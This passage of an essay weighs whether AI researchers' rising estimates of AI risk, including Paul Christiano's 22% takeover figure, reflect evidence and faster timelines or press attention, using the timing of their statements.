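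Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of AI risk half a year before ChatGPT was released, mostly after thinking harder about the question. In the 2023 study, the people who cited public attention as a reason for changing their views had become less worried. This collection is small, but nobody in it says that public fear led them to think AI was more dangerous.

It would be surprising if any researcher said that headlines had changed their beliefs. If Lewandowsky and colleagues are right that people underestimate how much they are influenced, a researcher swayed by headlines would probably not know it, and would be embarrassed to admit it if she did. Stated reasons are more trustworthy when they can be checked against dates. Carlsmith's beliefs changed before the wave of attention, so the attention can't have caused the change. Someone who first finds a 2014 argument convincing in September 2026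 would have more trouble showing that the attention had no influence.

Pointing out her own conflicts of interest also counts in a researcher's favour. In Palisade's series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the danger. His answer sounds sincere, but it is also convenient, since a person who needs to believe that his job is important may come to believe in the danger that makes it important.

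Paul Christiano's statement is the most informative of those from September because he had published figures before. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He helped develop the method companies use to train language models on human feedback, and people on both sides of the debate tend to take him seriously.

Chivers reported that in September he warned of a "meaningful risk", which could describe a 22% chance. The claim that the risk is "in the very near term" seems to be new. Suppose that in 2023 he put the risk before 2030 at 2%, and that he now puts it at 8%. He would have good reason to issue a warning even if his overall estimate were still 22%.

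Fast progress and the summer's hacking incidents would be enough to explain such a change without the press. The change would also fit the surveys, in which researchers' predicted dates have moved much further than their estimates of the danger. Someone who wants to defer to Christiano should therefore bring her predicted dates forward before she raises her estimate of the total risk, unless he publishes a new estimate.
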